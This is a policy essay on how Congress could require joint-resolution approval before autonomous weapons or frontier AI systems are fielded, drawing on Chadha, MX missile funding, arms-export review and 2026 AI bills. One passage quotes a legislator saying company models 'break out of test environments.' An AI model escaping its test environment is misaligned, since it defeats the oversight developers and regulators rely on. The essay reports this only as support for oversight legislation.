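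Legal definitions can become outdated as technology changes, as FISA's did once phone calls moved from satellites to cables. Drafters can reduce the problem by defining effects rather than technologies. The usual definition of an autonomous weapon describes what the weapon does, and the bills from Gillibrand, Kelly and Beyer all use nearly the same words. The meaning of "frontier AI model" is much less stable. Gillibrand's bill lets the secretary designate which models count, which keeps the term current but also lets the department decide how much of its own AI the reporting rules cover.

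## How an approval vote could work

Of the 2026 bills on military AI, only Gillibrand's would make the Pentagon wait for a joint resolution, a measure that passes both houses and goes to the president like any other bill. Most laws that give Congress a say over an executive decision let the decision take effect unless Congress objects in time. That difference has usually determined whether Congress or the president prevails, mainly because the Supreme Court ruled in INS v. Chadha (1983) that Congress can overturn an executive decision only by passing a measure through both houses and sending it to the president, who can veto it.

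### What the Supreme Court ruled out

Jagdish Chadha, a Kenyan-born student, stayed in the United States after his visa expired. In 1974 an immigration judge suspended his deportation because it would cause him extreme hardship. Immigration law let either house of Congress alone cancel a suspension, and in December 1975 the House canceled his and five others without a recorded vote.

In *INS v. Chadha* the Court held, 7 to 2, that the House could not do this. Chief Justice Warren Burger reasoned that the House had changed the legal rights of someone outside Congress, which is legislating. The Constitution requires legislation to pass both houses in the same form and go to the president to sign or veto. Two weeks later the Court also affirmed a ruling against a legislative veto that required both houses but bypassed the president. In his *Chadha* dissent, Justice Byron White counted nearly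 200 provisions that the decision would invalidate. He thought these vetoes had let Congress delegate broad powers without losing control of them.

Congress replaced many legislative vetoes with joint resolutions of disapproval, which the president can veto. Overriding him takes two thirds of each house, so if every member votes, he needs the support of only 34 senators or 146 representatives for his veto to stand. The 2020 resolution to end the use of force against Iran, which Goldsmith calls unprecedented, passed the Senate 55 to 45. President Trump vetoed it, and the Senate's attempt to override him failed with 49 votes in favor.

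When a law requires Congress to approve a president's action, either house can block the action by voting it down or not acting. A bipartisan Senate proposal from 2018 did not require approval. It would have let the president add new groups to the war on terrorism, required the president to notify Congress within 48 hours, and guaranteed a debate on whether to repeal the addition. Goldsmith recommends the idea, but with the support of 34 senators, a president could have vetoed any repeal and kept the group on the list.

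### Money that stayed locked

The MX was a nuclear missile with ten warheads, and the government had struggled to find a good place to put it. In November 1982 President Reagan proposed to pack 100 of them close together in Wyoming, on the theory that the first Soviet warheads to explode would destroy the ones behind them. In December the House voted 245 to 176 to remove the money for building the first missiles. The final spending law paid for more development but withheld part of the money until both houses approved a basing plan, and it set a 45-day period for the vote.

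Reagan appointed a commission under Brent Scowcroft, a retired general. It proposed putting the missiles in existing silos and developing a small single-warhead missile. To win votes, Reagan promised members more flexibility in arms talks with Moscow. In May 1983 the House released the money, 239 to 186, and the Senate followed, 59 to 39. The first test flight took place in June.

Congress had forced the president to abandon one plan for the MX and bargain for another, without canceling the missile. In 1985 it voted again on money for 21 more missiles, and later that year it capped deployment at 50, half of what Reagan wanted. The 1983 votes used a concurrent resolution, which does not go to the president for signature, about a month before *Chadha* made that form legally risky. The 1985 votes used joint resolutions.

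Congress handled anti-satellite weapons differently. The Air Force was developing a small interceptor that an F-15 fighter could launch at a satellite. At first Congress required only that the president certify, among other things, that he was trying in good faith to negotiate limits with the Soviet Union. Reagan did so in August 1985, and on September 13 the Air Force destroyed an American research satellite that was still sending back data. That December Congress barred spending on any test of the system against an object in space unless the Soviet Union tested such a weapon first. The Air Force aimed its remaining tests at the infrared light of stars and dropped the program in 1988. The spending ban stopped tests against objects in space, which the certification requirement had not done because the president could satisfy it with a signature.

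### Decisions that stand unless Congress objects

The Arms Export Control Act of 1976 requires the president to notify Congress of large weapons sales, generally 30 days ahead, or 15 for close allies. Congress can then pass a joint resolution of disapproval, but it has never blocked a sale that way. It came closest in 1986, when the Senate voted 73 to 22 and the House 356 to 62 against selling missiles to Saudi Arabia. Reagan vetoed the resolution and dropped the shoulder-fired Stingers from the package to win back senators. The Senate fell one vote short of overriding the veto, 66 to 34.

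The act also lets the president skip the waiting period in an emergency, but doesn't define one. In May 2019 the Trump administration declared an emergency over Iran and pushed through 22 sales, worth about $8 billion, to Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Jordan. Senator Robert Menendez had been holding up part of that package. Congress passed three resolutions of disapproval, but Trump vetoed them all and the overrides failed. Holds like Menendez's often work because the State Department normally consults committee leaders before it sends formal notice. But a hold has no legal force, so the administration could go ahead despite his.

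Under one statute on civilian nuclear exports, some agreements take effect unless Congress blocks them, while others need its approval. After India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, Congress set nine criteria for agreements to share nuclear technology, including international inspections of all the partner's nuclear activities. An agreement that meets all nine now takes effect after 90 days of continuous session unless Congress passes a law to block it. If the president exempts a country from any of the criteria, the agreement can take effect only after Congress passes a joint resolution of approval.

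An agreement with the United Arab Emirates took effect in December 2009 without a vote. India could not accept full inspections, so its agreement needed approval. In 2008 the House approved it by 298 to 117 and the Senate by 86 to 13. Congress has never blocked an agreement on either track. In 1985, however, it attached conditions to one with China, and these held up exports until President Clinton made the required certifications in 1998.

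Letting ordinary cases proceed without a vote and voting only on exceptions would suit AI well. Its weakness is that the president decides whether an agreement meets the criteria, and critics of the China agreement disputed his judgment.

### A procedure built from these parts

By default, neither the Pentagon nor any other agency should have money to field a covered AI system until Congress passes a joint resolution naming the system's mission. Each approval would then be an ordinary law, so *Chadha* would be no obstacle.

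The statute should define covered systems by what they do, for instance any system that can attack a person no operator has selected. The anti-satellite ban instead named one program, the "Space Defense System." When the Navy shot down a failing satellite with a missile defense interceptor in 2008, the ban had already lapsed, but its wording would not have covered the interceptor anyway. Supervised guns that fire only at incoming missiles could qualify for the notice track, as compliant nuclear agreements do. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, should publish its own view on which track a system belongs in. It could not make the final decision, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that Congress may not give executive power to an official it can remove, such as the head of the GAO.

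*Drones*, a 2013 article by former White House counsel Alberto Gonzales on killing American citizens abroad, helps show what an approval vote could leave out. Gonzales separates the decision to put someone on a target list from the decision to strike. He accepts criteria from Congress and a neutral check on the first, but thinks the president must be free to make the second without further approval. An approval vote on a kind of weapon and its mission is much closer to the first decision.

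The secretary would have to certify the system and attach the test results. To interpret them, members would need to know that a weapon that makes no errors in *n* independent trials could still have a true error rate as high as about 3/*n*, at the 95 percent confidence level. A weapon with no errors in 300 trials could therefore still err in about one of every hundred attacks, and ruling out a rate above one in a thousand would take about 3,000 trials without an error.

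Details that would help an enemy could go in a classified annex, which any member could read with a cleared aide. The government's legal interpretation would have to be public, because members who renewed Section 215 in 2011 did not know how the government interpreted it.

A fixed timetable would guarantee a vote. Committees would lose control of the resolution after a set number of days, and the Senate could not filibuster or amend it. Banning amendments makes members accept or reject the whole request, but it also keeps the two houses from passing different texts and enacting neither.

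The president could declare an emergency and use the system for 15 days, the same period FISA allows after Congress declares war, with notice to Congress within 48 hours. Both votes would then have to take place within those 15 days. The president could not declare a second emergency for the same conflict.

Goldsmith recommends that authorizations for war expire after two or three years, so that the president has to defend them in public. AI changes faster than wars do, so two years is long enough for an AI approval. It should end when the two years are up, without the kind of clause that kept Section 702 surveillance running.

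### One weapon, forty-five days

Suppose the Army wants drones that hunt enemy soldiers along a front in an allied country. Jamming there often cuts the drones' link to their operators, and when it does, the drones would choose their own targets. The Army's request covers a strip 20 kilometers deep that most civilians have fled. In 1,000 trials with stand-ins for civilians, the drones attacked none of them, while human crews working through the same jamming hit 11.

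| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The secretary sends Congress the certification and annex and publishes a summary. The money stays locked. |
| 1 | Party leaders in both houses introduce a resolution whose wording the statute has fixed. |
| 3 | The annex is open to every member. |
| 10 | The Pentagon's testing chief and the GAO send separate reports. |
| 11 to 24 | Committees hold hearings, at least one of them in public. The minority party picks one technical witness. |
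| 25 | The resolution goes to the floor whether or not the committees have acted. |
| 32 | The House must have voted by now, after at most ten hours of debate. |
| 42 | The Senate must have voted, under the same limit. A simple majority is enough. |
| 45 | The president signs, which unlocks the money and starts the two-year term. |

The reports on day 10 would give members specific evidence to debate at the hearings. The drone made no errors in its trials, so its true error rate is probably below 0.3 percent, and 2,000 attacks with civilians nearby could still include up to six wrong ones. The human crews' rate of 1.1 percent implies about 22. That is a serious argument for the drone, and members who opposed it would have to answer it. They might reply that actors on a test range don't behave like frightened people in a ruined village, and could ask how many of the trials took place at night.

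Suppose the House approves the request, 240 to 190, but the Senate rejects it, 47 to 53. The drones stay in storage. Under a disapproval rule, the same 53 senators would have needed 14 more votes, and two thirds of the House, to override a veto and get that result. The secretary could narrow the mission and try again, but he could not resubmit the same request on the same facts.

If the enemy broke through on day 20, the president could declare an emergency and launch the drones that afternoon. Both houses would then have to vote by day 35, and the drones would stop that day unless the resolution had become law. Commanders would object, with some reason, to a cutoff in the middle of a battle. But members who had read the test results and were watching a front collapse would be unlikely to vote no, and if they did, the president would have failed to persuade them when he should have been able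 to.

### Who would approve a frontier model

The three main bills on frontier AI in early December 2026 deal mostly with what companies build and release, and all leave the decision to an agency. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a common structure in which a new regulator in the Commerce Department sets up evaluations and the government can block dangerous models.

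| Bill | Who decides | On what evidence |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan's revision) | Companies decide on release, and the government can block a dangerous model | Assessments by independent verification organizations, with no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | The regulator must approve a model before release | Independent verification organizations |
| SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | The commerce secretary can block a model that seems unacceptably dangerous | Tests by government evaluators inside the companies, before internal use as well as release |

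The FRONTIER Act began as H.R. 9925, which Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced on July 23 with Trahan among the cosponsors (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Obernolte has not formally joined Trahan's revision. Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3 (Targeted News Service). Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act's licensing rule would in effect put the Trump administration's current practice into law, so Congress would again be legislating after the executive branch had started the practice.

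The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act published an outline on November 19 and a discussion draft about two weeks later. Rep. Sara Jacobs said that companies write their own rules while "their own models break out of test environments" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The draft would let the Commerce Department's AI testing center limit how fast a company's models may gain capabilities. It could also require "meaningful human oversight," which Hashim and colleagues read as the power to ban fully automated AI research. They consider the draft the strongest of the three. Most of it would not take effect for 18 months, but the power to order an emergency halt would start almost at once.

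An agency suits these decisions better than a vote of Congress, but the July text of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows how much power such a law can give one. The commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk, roughly a risk that one incident would cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed any number of times, with a new written finding each time. The penalty for violations would be up to $10 million a day.

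Congress's commerce and judiciary committees would get a copy of each order within three days. This would repeat the problem of separate streams, because the armed services and intelligence committees oversee the agencies most likely to be using the same model.

Requiring a vote to keep a suspension in force would be a mistake, because a deadlock in Congress would put a dangerous model back on the market. By contrast, a deadlock in a vote on deployment leaves the system in storage.

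These bills would not replace an approval vote on government use. The July FRONTIER text excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government" from its definition of catastrophic risk, so a lawful military deployment would fall outside that definition no matter how dangerous it was. The two systems could still share evidence. If government evaluators had already tested the model inside the Army's drone, their results should go in the annex. A 2025 Senate bill, S. 2938, would similarly have an agency test advanced systems and send Congress a detailed recommendation within 360 days, according to the text on congress.wiki.

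### Whether to create a joint committee

An AI weapon that contains a commercial model falls under at least four pairs of committees. A standing joint committee would give Congress one body with the clearances and staff to follow the whole subject, and members would not have to relearn it for every request.

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy is the obvious precedent for a single dedicated committee, but it is a discouraging one because it often pushed for a bigger nuclear program. A committee that controls all the legislation on a technology tends to attract members who like the technology, and companies would know whom to lobby. After *Chadha*, Congress also could not give such a committee a binding veto.

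The Joint Committee on Taxation is a better model. It has ten members and almost no power over bills, but its economists and lawyers serve both parties in both houses, and members generally accept their revenue estimates. A similar joint AI committee would employ people who can read a test report and would brief anyone who asked. The existing committees would keep control over bills, subject to the calendar. The joint committee's weak point would be its funding. In 1995, a new Republican majority defunded Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, which had a bipartisan board.

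### Getting around the vote

An agency that wants to avoid the vote would most likely claim that its system isn't autonomous because a person approves each target, even if that person has only three seconds to decide. The statute could require the software to log how long each approval takes, and treat the system as autonomous when the typical time falls below a minimum set for that kind of target. Officers could respond by waiting out the minimum without reviewing the target, so auditors would also have to check how often officers reject targets.

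Officials can also change the reasons they give. The July FRONTIER text makes its emergency orders the "exclusive means" by which anyone in the government, including the president, may restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That provision would not cover an official who cited espionage instead. FISA had an exclusivity clause too, and it did not stop the wiretapping program of 2001.

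A spending bar on AI should name every part of the executive branch, including the White House, and forbid officials to arrange a covered use through a company, a donor or a foreign government. In 1984 Congress barred the CIA, the Pentagon and any other agency "involved in intelligence activities" from spending money to support the rebels in Nicaragua. The staff of the National Security Council decided that this did not include them. They kept the rebels supplied with private donations and the profits from secret arms sales to Iran, which became the Iran-Contra scandal. The August 2026 program for private hackers makes a similar arrangement for AI easy to imagine.

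Even a clear ban on spending may not hold. In 2014 the Obama administration freed five Taliban prisoners in exchange for an American soldier without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that a spending law required. The GAO concluded that the Pentagon had broken the law, but nobody was punished. A president will probably risk breaking a notice rule for one quick operation, but fielding thousands of drones takes contracts, depots and months of payments, and many officials would have to approve spending they knew was barred. Unauthorized spending is a crime under the Antideficiency Act, though no official is known to have been charged with it.

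**Updates after approval.** The July FRONTIER text handles updates to suspended models well. An order automatically covers versions that the company fine-tunes, compresses or merges with another model, as well as later models trained largely on the suspended model's outputs. The text's general test for a "substantial modification" is weaker because it depends on whether a change "necessitates" a new assessment, which is what the test is supposed to determine.

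Congress could tie a weapon's approval to its mission and certified error rate. After each significant update, testers would repeat a fixed set of trials and add some that the contractor has not seen. An update that helps a drone see in fog would need only a notice if the error rate held. One that let it search for targets in towns would need another vote, however good the test results were. A drone whose error rate rose above the certified figure would be grounded until the testers were satisfied.

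**Changing the calendar.** The Constitution lets each house write its own rules, so a guaranteed vote lasts only as long as the majority wants it. In April 2008 the House under Speaker Nancy Pelosi switched off the fast-track deadline for a trade agreement with Colombia. In March 2025 a Republican House voted that the remaining days of its session would not count as calendar days under a law on national emergencies, which blocked votes on President Trump's tariffs. Under an approval rule, stopping the clock this way would hurt the president, because the money would stay unavailable until Congress approved it. A hostile majority could therefore refuse a weapon without voting on it. The simplest protection is to let a quarter of the members of either house demand a recorded vote on stopping the clock, so that the refusal would at least be public.

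Congress might approve every request. Goldsmith observes that political pressure tends to push members toward authorizing force when a president asks. Germany's Bundestag has approved every military mission that a government has formally put to it, although Chancellor Gerhard Schröder had to stake his office on the November 2001 vote over Afghanistan, which he won 336 to 326. This record is hard to interpret because governments avoid votes they expect to lose. But in August 2013 the British House of Commons voted 285 to 272 against supporting strikes on Syria, and the government accepted the result although it had no legal duty to.

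Requests would need to be rare enough for members to read them, perhaps a handful a year, so the notice track matters as much as the vote. Members' attention would fade first on renewals. For each one, the secretary should have to compare the weapon's record in the field with the test results he certified two years earlier, and the GAO should check both. If the drone that hit no civilians in 1,000 trials had killed 40 in a year of fighting, a member who voted to renew it would have to explain why.
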